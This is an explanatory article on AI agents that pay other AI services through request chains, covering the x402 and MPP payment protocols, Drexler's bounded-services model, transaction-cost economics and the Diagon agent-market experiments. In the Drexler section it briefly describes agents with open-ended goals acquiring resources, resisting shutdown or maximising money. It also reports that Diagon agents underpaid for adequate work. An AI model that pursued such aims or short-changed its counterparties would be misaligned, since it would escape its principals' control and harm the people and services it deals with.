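# AI agents as buyers of AI services: request chains between machines and the human-request criterion

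## What does an AI agent buy, and what is the human-request criterion?

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal. Since 2025, a growing number of agents have been able to spend money. Someone gives the agent a budget, and it buys data, answers from other AI models, computing power, or finished work from other automated services. Those services have their own budgets and buy from other services in turn. A person may start the chain, but many of the requests in it pass from one program to another. This doesn't fit well with the familiar view that AI services act only when a person asks.

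### A report on heat pumps

In this invented example, a woman who wants to replace her gas boiler asks her AI assistant for a report on local heat-pump installers and tells it to spend no more than $5. The assistant pays a research service $2.00 for the report. The research service buys 60 data queries at $0.01 each, on installers' licences, prices and reviews, and pays $0.50 to a checking agent, a program that looks for errors in the draft. The checking agent has no large model of its own, so it pays a provider $0.08 for model inference, which means running a trained AI model on the draft and returning the output. The provider's software rents computing power from a company that owns the machines.

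| Step | Who asks | Whom | For what | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The woman | Her assistant | A report on installers | Cap of $5.00 |
| 2 | The assistant | Research service | The finished report | $2.00 |
| 3 | Research service | Data sellers | 60 queries | $0.60 |
| 3 | Research service | Checking agent | A check of the draft | $0.50 |
| 4 | Checking agent | Inference provider | One run of a model | $0.08 |
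| 5 | Inference provider | Owner of the machines | Computing power | Left open |

A delegation step is one handover of a request from one party to the next. In the example, the longest line, from the woman to the rented machines, has five steps, and the line from her to a data seller has three. There are 65 steps in total, counting each of the 60 queries separately. Together they form a request chain, the series of requests that starts with a first instruction and continues through services that each request part of the work from others. A request chain can branch, as the table shows.

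The payments get smaller further down the chain. The research service spends $1.10 of its $2.00 and keeps $0.90. The checking agent keeps $0.42. Excluding machine rent, the payments add up to $3.18, although the woman spent only $2.00.

Her assistant acts on her behalf, which makes her its principal. The research service's principal is the company that runs it, pays its bills and keeps the $0.90. The assistant is the research service's client. So a request can travel down an unbroken chain while the principal changes at nearly every step. Some parties in the chain may not be AI systems. A data seller, for example, may be an ordinary database that charges for each lookup.

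### What agents buy

Real purchases of this kind resemble the invented ones. Grigera Naón (2026) describes the usual arrangement in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, a report on research by the blockchain analysts Chainalysis. A developer puts digital dollars into an agent's wallet, and the agent pays for services as it works, with no person approving each purchase. It may pay for up-to-date information, help from a more capable AI model, or an automated tool that checks software for security flaws. Developers also give agents budgets for computing power.

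The four main kinds of purchase are data, inference, computing power and subcontracted work. The security check and the checking agent in the example are both subcontracted work, because the buyer gets a finished piece of work rather than an input to its own. The distinction between subcontracting and inference is not sharp. An agent that asks a stronger model for help is buying inference if it will work on the raw output itself, and subcontracting if it hands over the problem.

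The prices in the example are realistic. According to *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, a page by the investment firm a16z crypto, Firecrawl sells web scraping (the automatic collection of text from websites) at $0.01 per query. Other firms sell browser sessions and image generation per query. All of them also take cards, but pay-per-query lets a developer or an agent try a tool once without a subscription.

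*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) describes the same change for financial firms. These firms already buy market data, news analysis, risk scores, sanctions checks and model inference, mostly through subscriptions and long contracts. An agent can instead buy a single query, dataset slice, inference call, validation or delivered piece of work. A person or a machine then has to decide many times a day whether to buy.

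*Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) offers the closest real parallel to the woman's request. It tested twelve configurations, each an AI model with particular settings, on 80 payment tasks and 76 research questions. In the payment tasks, a client sets a budget and wants an expense report. The agent picks the sellers and decides what to check. Before paying, it can compare a quote with the listed price, check whether the quote has expired, and review its own earlier purchases. One task asked for the combined market value of two companies, which the agent had to calculate from closing prices and numbers of shares. The research questions were looser, such as who held a certain position, or which market had moved and why. The sellers in the payment tasks were simulated, but the data purchases in both parts settled in real digital dollars on a public blockchain.

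Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, a summary of research that Visa commissioned, separates "macro commerce" from "micro commerce". In macro commerce, an agent books a flight or manages a subscription for a person, and the payments resemble ordinary online purchases. In micro commerce, one piece of software pays another, often for a small amount of computing power or a call to an API (an interface through which programs use each other's functions), and the payment is usually well under a dollar. Payment standards have begun to divide along similar lines. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, lists one from OpenAI and Stripe that connects AI assistants to merchants, and another from Stripe and Tempo for payments between machines.

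If the woman read her report and told the assistant to book an installer and pay the deposit, that would be macro commerce. The $2.00 for the report and every purchase below it in the chain are micro commerce. The assistant acts for her in both cases. Visa's two categories separate purchases well by size and type of seller, but not by whether they trace back to a person's request. From the second step of the example on, software is paying software, but those payments still result from the woman's request.

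It is also easy to overestimate how much agents buy. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats whether agents pay on their own for data and computing power as an empirical question. Hodge's answer is that most of the volume on x402, the most widely used payment protocol for agents, does not come from agents.

### Drexler's AI services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives a careful version of the familiar picture of AI as services, and it predates the payments. It defines a service as a task that a system performs to serve a client, and says services are typically optimised "to deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". A glossary entry on the forum LessWrong adapts this to define an AI service as an AI system that meets those three bounds for some task. The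 research service in the example qualifies because it delivers one report for at most $2.00, presumably within a few minutes.

Drexler wrote against a picture of AI's future, common in earlier writing on AI risk, in which a single, very capable agent improves itself and pursues its own goal indefinitely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued in 2014 that a wide range of such goals would lead an agent to the same intermediate aims: staying in existence, keeping its goals intact, becoming more intelligent, improving its technology and acquiring resources. On that view, an agent with a goal that is never finished would be dangerous even if it were not malicious.

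Drexler's reply was that nobody has to build such a thing to get what people want from advanced AI. AI systems come out of research and development, and people value them for the tasks they perform. If developers automate more and more tasks, including the development of new AI services, the result can be fully general, with a service for every need or a way to make one. No single system has to hold all the abilities and use them to pursue its own goals. His standard example is a superb translation system, which might have extensive knowledge of chemistry, history and human motives but has no aim beyond translating the text it is given. Systems like this can start up on demand, whereas an organism has to exist continuously. A system with a bounded task also has little reason to hoard resources or resist being switched off.

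Drexler's proposal leaves room for agents. In his 2018 London talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, which shares its title with his report, he says he is inclined to call a system an agent if it plans, interacts with the world, and is best thought of as directed towards goals. Many useful services, including self-driving cars, are agents by that definition. The checking agent is therefore both an agent and a service. The important distinction in Drexler's scheme is between bounded tasks and open-ended goals.

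Drexler thought AI development already followed this pattern, and his report recommended keeping to it on purpose. He also conceded that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

### The human-request criterion

The picture of AI as services often comes with a simpler test, the human-request criterion. Under this criterion, an AI service acts only because a person asked for the result, directly or through others. A translation program that runs when somebody pastes in a text would pass, but a system that starts up on its own, decides that it needs money and looks for customers would not.

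This test is reconstructed from Drexler's statements, since he does not state it himself, and those statements do not all support the same conclusion.

He comes closest in his remarks on where services originate. He writes of developing new services "in response to human demand", and he wants concrete human goals to guide that work. Elsewhere, human requests come first on his list of what should inform a new service's purpose, but the list also includes inferred preferences and feedback from earlier use. All these passages concern building a service, and they leave open who may call on it once it exists. A company could build the checking agent because human customers wanted one, and then sell every check to other programs.

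Drexler's definition of services requires a client, but the client need not be human. He notes that in software engineering the client and the provider may both be computational processes. The definition excludes an autonomous system whose actions serve no external client, which he thinks is better described in terms of goals than services. This comes close to the second half of the human-request criterion, which excludes self-starting systems. But a program counts as an external client, so the definition lacks the first half of the criterion, the requirement of a human request.

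Machine clients are also integral to his model. He expects each complex service to operate "not only as a server, but as a client" of narrower ones. In one of his examples, the managing component of a translation system passes fragments of a sentence to a few small specialist networks, picked from a pool of thousands. He also sketches how software could match tasks to services on a large scale, with some components requesting services and others providing them. The heat-pump chain is an example of this arrangement in which each component belongs to a different company that bills for its work.

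In practice, an agent's action can also meet either the human-request criterion or Drexler's bounds without meeting the other. The checking agent's $0.08 purchase is tightly bounded, but a program requested it. Drexler warns that people may build highly adaptive agents with open-ended goals, such as "money-maximizers", and says that these present particularly difficult problems. A money-maximiser that a person has switched on acts because a person asked, at least on a generous reading, but that request does not limit what it then does.

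Still, the reconstruction is useful because it makes explicit an assumption that many people find reassuring about the services picture. Services have clients, and if a client is a program, that program has a client too. People expect this chain to lead back to a person who wanted something. In his talk, Drexler described services as doing "something that someone supposedly wants", and under the criterion that "someone" must be a person.

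The chain in the heat-pump example leads back to a person, but it has four features that are easy to confuse. It is five steps long. Its first instruction is narrow because it covers only one report under a fixed cap. The woman authorised her assistant to spend, but the research service bought its data and its check under the authority of the company that runs it. The benefit is shared between the woman, who gets the report, and several firms, which earn a margin. Any of these features could change without the others. For example, an instruction to "find ways to earn money and keep going" would be far more open than hers, even if the assistant hired no one and the chain stopped after one step.

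Of the 65 requests in the example, only the first comes from a person. If the criterion counted only requests made "directly", it would cover the assistant but not the research service, the checking agent or the inference provider, although each does an ordinary, bounded job. The later requests meet the criterion only because of the words "or through others". The woman did not ask for a checking agent and probably does not know that one exists. The inference provider receives a draft text and eight cents from a program. Unless somebody has attached a record of where the request began, the provider cannot tell whether a person started the chain.

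## How does one agent hire and pay another service?

In the heat-pump example, the research service pays a checking agent $0.50 to look for errors in its draft. The two programs need shared protocols (published rules for the messages that programs exchange) for both the work and the payment. The Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent cover requesting and returning the work, while x402 and the Machine Payments Protocol cover quoting and paying the price.

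### Finding a seller and asking for the work

The research service's developer may have chosen a checking agent in advance and written its address into the software. Otherwise, the software can search a catalogue such as the one described in x402's *Bazaar (Discovery Layer)*. The software sends a query in ordinary words and gets back listings, each giving a service's address, its price, the inputs it expects and the wallet that receives payment. The Bazaar's makers say it is still at an early stage, closer to the old Yahoo search than to Google.

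Sellers don't have to apply to be listed in the catalogue. According to Coinbase, the cryptocurrency company where x402 began, a listing appears within 10 to 15 minutes of a first successful payment, which new sellers can make themselves. Coinbase tells buyers to treat the Bazaar as "a catalog, not an endorsement". Coinbase has no way to delist a bad seller, although a service that stops receiving traffic gradually drops in the search results.

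Once the research service has an address, it can ask for the work through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications to outside tools. A seller runs a server that offers one or more tools, each with a name, a description and a set of inputs. The buyer's program sends a tool call, which names the tool and supplies the inputs, and the server returns a result. The checking agent might offer a tool that takes a text and returns a list of errors. A tool call looks the same to the buyer whether a database, an AI model or a chain of subcontractors produces the answer.

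The current version of MCP dates from 28 July 2026. Earlier versions began with a handshake that opened a session between the two programs. According to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), each request now stands alone and carries the protocol version and the client's identity and capabilities, so any copy of the seller's server can answer it. In the announcement's example, the client's "identity" is a software name and version. Two new headers (labelled lines sent before a web message's main content) give the request type and tool name, so a company's gateway can route or meter calls without reading their main content.

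Two smaller changes matter more for request chains. When a tool needs a missing detail or a confirmation halfway through a call, the server can now return a result marked "input required", and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. This feature was announced with a human user in mind. In the heat-pump chain, however, the question goes to the research service. MCP does not require the question to reach the woman, so the research service can answer it, pass it up to her assistant or abandon the call.

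The other change is that the July release deprecates sampling, a feature that let a tool's server use the client's AI model. Existing uses will work for at least another year, but new ones are discouraged. The checking agent could have used sampling to ask the research service to run a model for it. Without sampling, it has to find a model elsewhere, which in the example means the $0.08 purchase from the inference provider.

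Agent2Agent (A2A) treats the seller as an agent with a job to do rather than as a tool. Google introduced it in April 2025 and that June handed it to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. An A2A seller publishes an agent card, a machine-readable description of what the agent can do and how to reach it. Agent cards can also include prices or payment requirements, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents. The buyer sends a message, and the seller can open a task with its own identifier and status, such as working, waiting for input, completed or failed. The buyer can check on the task later.

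Neither agent has to reveal its internal workings, so the research service may not learn that the checking agent rents its model. A2A suits longer jobs in which buyer and seller may exchange several messages. MCP now partly overlaps with it through an extension, also called Tasks, that lets a client check on a long-running call. Either protocol would work for a short draft.

### The x402 exchange

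In 1997, the web's engineers reserved status code 402 to mean "Payment Required", just as 404 means that a page cannot be found. According to Visa, fixed card fees made small online payments uneconomic, and the web came to rely on advertising instead. Coinbase revived the code with x402 in May 2025. *Introducing x402 V2* (Reppel, Roscoe and Nickerson, 2025) announced the current version that December. Coinbase has since handed x402 over to the x402 Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation and launched in April 2026 with forty members.

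The exchange involves a buyer, a seller and usually a facilitator, a service that checks payments and submits them to a blockchain, the public ledger on which the money moves. The x402 specification defines the messages, and x402's *Facilitator* gives their order. The $0.50 check would go like this:

1. The research service sends its request without a payment. The checking agent's server replies with code 402 and its terms. These describe the service and list the acceptable ways to pay, each with a network, a currency, an amount, a receiving address and a time limit. USDC, the usual currency, is a stablecoin (a digital coin pegged to the dollar) that counts in millionths of a dollar, so the amount reads 500000.
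2. The research service picks one of the options and signs an authorisation. This has six fields: the payer's address, the recipient's address, the amount, a start time, an end time and a random number that prevents anyone from using the authorisation twice. The research service then repeats its request with the authorisation attached.
3. The server passes the authorisation to the facilitator, which checks the signature, the payer's balance, the amount, the time window and the match with the terms. The facilitator also simulates the transfer to see whether it would succeed. No money has moved yet.
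4. The checking agent does the work. In the example, this is when it spends its own $0.08 on inference.
5. The server asks the facilitator to settle. The facilitator broadcasts the transfer, waits for the blockchain to confirm it and returns a transaction reference. Settlement is the completed transfer of the money.
6. The server sends the list of errors to the research service, together with a record of the settlement.

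The money goes straight from the buyer's wallet to the seller's, so the facilitator never holds it. The facilitator also cannot change the amount or the recipient, because that would invalidate the signature. A seller can also do the facilitator's job itself.

Version 2 puts all the payment data into three headers. A separate form for MCP does not use code 402.

| What the message carries | Header on an ordinary web request | Place in an MCP tool call |
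|---|---|---|
| The seller's terms | PAYMENT-REQUIRED | A tool result marked as an error, with the terms inside |
| The buyer's signed authorisation | PAYMENT-SIGNATURE | The "x402/payment" entry in the call's metadata |
| The settlement record | PAYMENT-RESPONSE | The "x402/payment-response" entry in the result's metadata |

Agentic AI Foundation's *402 Payment Required*, an article from September 2026, follows one paid call through both forms. The tool being called counts how often each word occurs in a text and charges 1,100 units, or $0.0011. The test used a real signature but simulated the settlement. The article focuses mainly on what companies can do with the new headers. A gateway can now read the tool's name and price without opening the message. However, the headers alone do not prove payment, and a trusted component must still confirm that they match the request inside.

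The specification does not cover budgets. Buyers set their own, often with a vendor's software. Coinbase's software can cap each payment and the total over a period, and restrict which sellers the agent may pay. The $5.00 cap on the woman's assistant would be a limit of this kind, and the seller does not see it.

### Late, wrong or missing work

The order of the six steps puts both sides at some risk. The checking agent works after the facilitator has verified the payment but before the money moves. If the buyer's wallet empties in the meantime, settlement fails and the agent isn't paid its $0.08. The same can happen if the payment authorisation expires before settlement. In the specification's example it lasts 65 seconds, so for a ten-minute check the seller would have to ask for a longer window or take the money before starting.

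The buyer pays before it sees the result. Coinbase says that ordinary x402 payments are irreversible once settled and that there are no chargebacks, the forced refunds that card networks can impose on a seller. A seller that wants to give a refund sends the money back to the payer's address. The ledger can show that the buyer paid $0.50 but not whether anyone checked the draft. Zhang and colleagues list this separation of payment from service among the main unsolved problems of agent payments.

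x402's *Signed Offers & Receipts* describes an optional extension in which the seller's server signs its terms when it quotes a price and signs a receipt when it delivers. A buyer who paid and received nothing would have the signed offer and the transfer on the ledger as evidence. The receipt is weaker evidence against poor work. It records the service's address, the payer's wallet, the network, the time and, optionally, the transaction reference. It does not include a fingerprint of the result, so a thorough check and an empty reply would produce the same receipt. Coinbase's software leaves the extension off unless a developer adds it.

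Software can also lose track of a payment. Coinbase warns that a buyer may pay twice if it signs a new payment after the facilitator has broadcast a transfer but before the network has confirmed it. On the Solana blockchain, a facilitator may report success several times for one transfer, which a dishonest buyer could use to get several deliveries for one payment. The standard x402 software for Solana now blocks such duplicates.

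### Why a card cannot settle one cent

A card fee usually has a fixed part and a part proportional to the price. If the fixed part is F, the proportional rate is r and the price is p, the fee takes a share F/p + r of each payment. As p shrinks, F/p grows without limit. A common list price for small online merchants in the United States is 30 cents plus 2.9%. Coinbase's facilitator charges sellers a flat $0.001 per settlement after the first 1,000 each month, which are free. For three purchases in the heat-pump chain, the fees would be:

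| Purchase | Price | Card fee | Card fee as share of price | Facilitator fee as share of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One data query | $0.01 | $0.30 | About 3,000% | 10% |
| The check | $0.50 | $0.31 | 63% | 0.2% |
| The report | $2.00 | $0.36 | 18% | 0.05% |

At these rates, a card payment of less than about 31 cents costs the seller more than it brings in. If the research service paid for its 60 queries by card one at a time, the fees would be about $18 on $0.60 of data, compared with $0.06 through the facilitator.

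The facilitator's fee also sets a minimum price, though a far lower one. Coinbase points out that a service priced at $0.001 earns nothing after the fee. The word-counting tool in the Agentic AI Foundation's test would earn $0.0001 per call.

The size of real payments is less clear than vendors suggest. Visa puts the average on both x402 and the newer Machine Payments Protocol at a fraction of a cent, but its adjusted totals from April 2026 work out to about 14 cents per transaction on x402 and 22 cents on the Machine Payments Protocol. A 30-cent fee would exceed either average, so Visa's conclusion about cards still holds despite the mistake.

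Sellers have long worked around card fees on small payments by bundling them. A customer buys $10 of credit by card, the fee takes about 6%, and the seller deducts a cent for each query. Sellers can therefore charge a cent per query, even though card fees rule out settling each cent separately. Bundling works well for a buyer who returns often, but badly for a program that wants one query from a seller it has never used, because somebody has to open an account and enter a card first. Coinbase presents x402 as a way to skip that human setup, but acknowledges that somebody still has to put money in the agent's wallet.

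### One deposit for many small payments

The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), which the payments company Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo launched in March 2026, has bundling built in. Ryan, Moxey and colleagues (2026) define its core in *The "Payment" HTTP Authentication Scheme*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The September version expires in March 2027 unless a new one replaces it.

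The basic loop resembles x402. The server answers a request with code 402 and a "challenge" that states the terms, the client repeats the request with a "credential" that proves payment, and the server returns the result, usually with a receipt. The challenge can also contain a digest, a short fingerprint of the request's content. If the research service got a price for checking one draft and then sent a different draft, the digests would not match and the server would have to refuse the request. The basic x402 signature lacks this protection because its six fields cover who pays whom, how much and when, but not what the payment is for.

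MPP also depends less on digital coins. Its *Protocol overview* lists two payment methods in production, stablecoins on Tempo's blockchain and cards through Stripe. It describes three common types of payment: a single charge, a recurring subscription, and a session, in which many small charges count against a spending limit agreed in advance.

Suppose the research service buys all 60 queries from one data seller. It first deposits $1.00 into a payment channel, an account on the blockchain that links this buyer to this seller. With its first query it sends a voucher, a signed message that lets the seller collect $0.01 in total. The second voucher raises the total to $0.02, and the sixtieth to $0.60. Because each voucher covers all the queries so far, the seller needs only the latest one. The seller's server checks each signature without waiting for the blockchain, so MPP sessions can run faster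 than the network could settle separate payments. When the buyer is done, the seller submits the last voucher and collects $0.60. The remaining $0.40 goes back to the research service.

According to Tempo's *MPP Sessions*, a session takes two blockchain transactions, one to open it and one to settle, however many payments it contains. Without a session, the 60 queries would need 60 transactions. Settling each payment separately would also take longer. Coinbase aims to complete 95% of settlements on Base, a low-cost blockchain, within 0.9 seconds. At that speed, settlement could add most of a minute to 60 queries made one after another.

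A session uses fewer transactions than separate charges only if the buyer pays the same seller at least three times. If each of the 60 queries went to a different seller, sessions would double the number of transactions. A simple charge works better in a chain where a program buys once from whichever seller is cheapest.

Sessions also reduce the refund problem, because the seller never receives the unspent part of the deposit. MPP's *Refunds* confirms that there is no dedicated procedure for refunding money the seller has already collected. As in x402, the seller decides whether to send it back.

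The owner of an MPP wallet can limit how an agent uses it. In one MPP example, the agent receives a key that works for seven days and lets it spend at most ten dollar-pegged coins a day, with only one recipient allowed. During that week, the agent can keep buying within those limits without asking anyone again.

x402 has an answer to sessions in a scheme that settles payments in batches, but it is less mature. Coinbase has withdrawn it from its standard software for sellers because of a fault that could accept a buyer's payment without paying the seller. A simpler x402 scheme lets the buyer authorise a maximum and the seller collect the actual cost, which would suit a checking agent that charges by the length of the draft.

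Card networks also want to handle these payments. In October 2026, Mastercard's *What happens when AI agents start paying each other?* presented Agent Pay for Machines. It extends Agent Pay, which lets AI agents spend through a card account with a substitute card number and limits set by the account holder. Zhang and colleagues argued in April that the original Agent Pay is a poor fit for frequent small payments, because the card network has to authorise each one separately. The new product could meet this objection by authorising a total once and adding up the small charges, as an MPP session does, or by settling them outside the card system.

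### What the parties learn about each other

After a completed x402 purchase, the four parties who can see some of it know different things.

| Party | Knows | Does not know from the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Checking agent | The draft, the payer's wallet address, and that the wallet held enough money | Who controls the wallet, what its budget is, and who wanted the report |
| Research service | The price, the seller's wallet address, the result and the transaction reference | How the seller did the check and whom it paid for help |
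| Facilitator | Both addresses, the amount, and usually a description of the service | The draft and the list of errors |
| Anyone who reads the ledger | Both addresses, the amount and the time | What the money bought |

An x402 payment doesn't show whether a person is behind it. The x402 specification defines the client as "any application or agent" that requests access, and its message formats identify the payer only by a wallet address. They have no field for a human user, a principal or the instruction that led to the purchase. This follows from the protocol's purpose, since Reppel and colleagues want payments to work the same way "whether the actor is a human, an app, or an agent".

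MPP leaves out the same information. In the draft by Ryan and colleagues, the field that identifies the payer is optional, and servers must not require user accounts. The draft advises some clients, particularly browser wallets, to get a user's explicit confirmation before they pay. But the credential has no field to record that confirmation, so a seller cannot tell whether a person approved the payment.

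The existing checks concern wallets. Coinbase's facilitator compares both addresses with US sanctions lists and looks for signs of financial crime. An x402 extension lets a buyer prove that it controls a wallet, for example to use something it has already paid for. A program can pass both checks as easily as a person can. The content of a request may hint at who is behind it. A draft about heat-pump installers in one town suggests a householder with an old boiler, but a company that compiles such reports in bulk and hopes to sell them later would send the same draft.

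The basic messages do not link one purchase to the next either, and the specification leaves developers to group related payments themselves. When the checking agent buys its $0.08 of inference, it pays from its own operator's wallet with a new authorisation that contains no reference to the $0.50 it is about to earn. Someone reading the ledger might guess from the timing that the two payments are related, but that would be hard if the wallets handled many payments.

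Developers can add what is missing, because both protocols accept optional data. Other standards, such as the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), use signed mandates to record what a principal has allowed an agent to buy.

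## Why do agents subcontract, and how long do the chains get?

The research service in the heat-pump example could check its own draft and keep the $0.50 it pays the checking agent. Economists call this the make-or-buy decision, and their explanation of it predates computers.

### Making or buying

Coase (1937) argued in *The Nature of the Firm* that firms exist, even though prices can coordinate production without them, because using a market is costly. A buyer has to find out the relevant prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. An employer avoids much of this with a single contract, in which a worker agrees to follow directions within certain limits. But organising work inside a firm gets more expensive as the firm grows, and managers make more mistakes. A firm therefore expands until organising one more transaction internally would cost as much as leaving it to the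 market or to another firm.

For a single purchase, let p be the outside price, t the cost of the deal (finding a seller, agreeing terms and checking the result) and c the cost of doing the work in-house. The firm buys if p + t < c.

Suppose an in-house check would cost the research service $0.70, because its general-purpose model needs several long runs to catch what the checking agent's specialised software finds quickly. If the checking agent charges $0.50, buying makes sense as long as choosing a seller and reviewing the result cost less than $0.20. An employee on $30 an hour who spends five minutes on those tasks costs $2.50, so the company would keep the work in-house. A program might spend $0.01 on comparing sellers and $0.03 on sampling the result. The bought check would then cost $0.54, saving the service $0.16.

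If the cost of making a deal falls to a fraction of a cent, much smaller advantages justify buying. Suppose the service can collect one installer's record itself for $0.013, while a data seller charges $0.010. Buying saves $0.002 if the deal costs $0.001 to make, but loses money if it costs $0.04. Bundling has a similar effect, because if the service chooses one data seller for all 60 queries, a deal that costs $0.04 to make adds less than a tenth of a cent to each. Coase made the same point about long contracts, which save the cost of making several short ones.

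*Coase Meets Bellman* (Kikuchi, Nishimura and colleagues, 2019) models how transaction costs affect a chain of firms. Each firm does a share of the work on a product and buys the rest, part-finished, from the next firm up the chain. In-house costs rise faster than the share of work a firm takes on, because large operations are hard to manage. Transaction costs add a fraction τ to the price of every purchase. In equilibrium, each firm takes on work until the last piece costs as much to do in-house as to buy.

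If in-house costs rise with the square of a firm's share, their solution becomes simple. Let θ = 1/(1 + τ). The firm that sells the final product does a share 1 − θ of the work, its supplier does θ(1 − θ), the next supplier θ²(1 − θ), and so on. The first n firms together do 1 − θⁿ, which gives these results:

| Deal cost as a share of price | Work done by the final firm | Firms needed for 90% of the work |
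|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 6 |
| 10% | 9% | 25 |
| 1% | 1% | 232 |

Real chains are unlikely to reach 232 firms. In the model, firms can divide the work at any point for free, and the cost of a deal is proportional to its price. In practice, checking a cheap result can take as much effort as checking an expensive one. Still, the model shows that the number of firms can respond strongly when deals get cheaper.

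### What agents add to the cost of a deal

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, apply Coase's argument to AI agents. Much of the cost of using markets is human labour spent on learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and monitoring compliance, and agents could do this work at very low marginal cost. Because an agent uses computing power rather than scarce human time, it can start negotiating earlier and hold out for longer than a person would. Shahidi and colleagues expect that the boundary between what firms make and what they buy may shift significantly.

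They leave aside how AI changes the cost of production, so it is hard to say which way the boundary will move. The model that helps the research service compare checking agents can also help it check drafts. If the in-house cost fell from $0.70 to $0.45 while the outside price stayed at $0.50, the service would stop buying even if deals were free. Subcontracting grows only if deal costs fall faster than the supplier's price advantage.

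Making deals easier also creates problems. Shahidi and colleagues' main example is congestion. AI has made it so easy to apply for jobs that many firms report several times as many applications as before, which makes it harder to pick the right person. A checking agent could face the same problem if thousands of programs asked it for quotes and few bought anything. Websites already bear the cost of automated visitors, and the network company Cloudflare now lets site owners charge crawlers for access. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to add charges or limits to other actions that agents make too easy, such as posting and listing goods. Any charges would offset some of the savings from using agents.

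Sellers may respond too. Price differences between shops persisted after online search arrived, partly because sellers made their offers harder to compare. Many economists had predicted that online search would eliminate those differences. *The Coasean Singularity?* is also largely a forecast, so this precedent is a good reason to look for evidence from markets where agents actually trade.

### The Diagon experiments

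Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) built such a market, called Diagon, in *When Agent Markets Arrive*. It had 25 agents, five on each of five inexpensive models: DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-4.7 Flash, GPT-5.4 nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each agent began with $1 of simulated money and a speciality, such as data science or web media. The main experiment ran three times, for 24 rounds each time.

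In every round, each agent received two tasks from a pool of 234, which included professional assignments, data queries and exercises in calling software functions. An agent could not do its own tasks, so it had to act as a poster and offer them to the other agents, who bid as contractors. Each bid had a price, hidden from rival bidders, and a short proposal. The poster chose a winner based on price, reputation and proposal. The winning contractor then started a temporary agent, called a worker, and paid its running costs. The contractor chose which of three Claude models the worker ran on, its level of effort and any specialist instructions.

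The poster inspected the result and chose to pay between 50% and 100% of the bid. The contractor had no court or arbitrator that could award it more. Both sides' public records showed the payment, so a poster that often underpaid would get a bad reputation. Every six rounds, a copy of the richest agent replaced the poorest one, but the copy did not inherit the original's reputation.

For comparison, Liu and colleagues ran the same population with every agent doing its own tasks. The Gini coefficient in the table measures inequality, from 0 (all equal) to 1 (one agent has everything).

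| Measure | Market | Working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Mean final wealth | $166.0 | $50.5 |
| Successful tasks | 59.3% | 49.7% |
| Gini coefficient of wealth | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Gini coefficient of contracts won or tasks done | 0.39 | 0.28 |

Agents in the market ended with more than three times the wealth of agents working alone, a surplus of about $115 each. The accounting rules inflate that gain, because an agent that posts a task collects its full value however badly the contractor does it, while an agent working alone earns in proportion to the quality of its work. The rise in successful tasks from about 50% to 59% is better evidence that trade helped, because it does not depend on who got paid. A few strong agents won a disproportionate share of the contracts, although wealth was spread more evenly than among agents working alone.

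Diagon counts a transaction as disputed if the poster pays less than 95% of the bid, and about 42% of the 1,957 transactions were disputed. Most of these disputes were over poor work, but posters underpaid for 14% of the 1,161 jobs that scored at least half marks, and these made up about a fifth of all disputes. Posters also overpaid for work that scored zero, giving contractors 59% of their bid on average rather than the guaranteed half. Reputation helped predict disputes, but the rate of unfair disputes did not fall over time.

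Liu and colleagues also changed the rules one at a time, with a single run for each change. When agents could see their trading partners' model family, the share of trade between families fell from 86% to 67%. Telling agents to be honest led to more disputes, because honest posters marked poor work down.

The run most relevant to Coase concerned contract size. In the main experiment, Liu and colleagues multiplied each task's reward and running cost by ten to imitate a bundle of similar jobs. Without the multiplier, agents went bankrupt because the model calls for bidding, choosing and judging cost more than a single task could earn. Diagon has almost no settlement fees, so low fees alone do not make small contracts worthwhile. However, a catalogue with fixed prices needs far less deliberation than an auction and could support smaller deals than Diagon did.

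### Helpers inside a firm

Diagon's contractor sells its services to the poster for a price and gives its worker an order. The worker is a subagent, a helper that an agent starts for part of a job, and it has no wallet or interest of its own. In Coase's terms, hiring the contractor is a market transaction, while starting the worker is direction inside a firm.

Buying from another firm's agent and using an in-house subagent both add a delegation step to a request chain, but only the purchase needs a payment, so counting payments misses the steps inside firms. If the research service in the heat-pump chain replaced the checking agent with its own subagent, the longest line would still have five steps, but the $0.50 payment would disappear and the research service would buy the $0.08 of inference itself.

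It can also suggest trade between firms where there is none. Ling and colleagues point out that one operator may control many of the paying and receiving wallets. An x402 payment can pass between two programs with the same owner.

### How deep chains go

There appears to be no published measurement from 2025 or 2026 of how long chains of paid requests between firms get. Measuring this from basic x402 records would be difficult, because they do not link one purchase to the next. Diagon cannot be used to measure it either, because its rules fix the sequence of poster, contractor and worker in advance.

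The best evidence comes from inside firms. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) analysed 7,244 working sessions of two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In 563 of them (7.8%), the agent started at least one subagent. No subagent in the data started another, so the longest chain had two delegation steps, from the user to the agent and from the agent to a subagent.

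Other studies count subagents without measuring how deeply they nest. The counts vary widely:

- *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) found that the mean number of subagents rose from 16 to 68 per task as long coding tasks got harder.
- In accounting tasks, *APEX-Accounting* (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 delegated in 89% of runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in only 12–13%. The models that delegated most did not gain most from the software that let them do so.
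- *Singularity-Bench* (2026) allowed GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 to use subagents on an engineering task, and neither started any until the testers required it.

A task with 68 subagents can still be only two steps deep, if the main agent starts them all itself.

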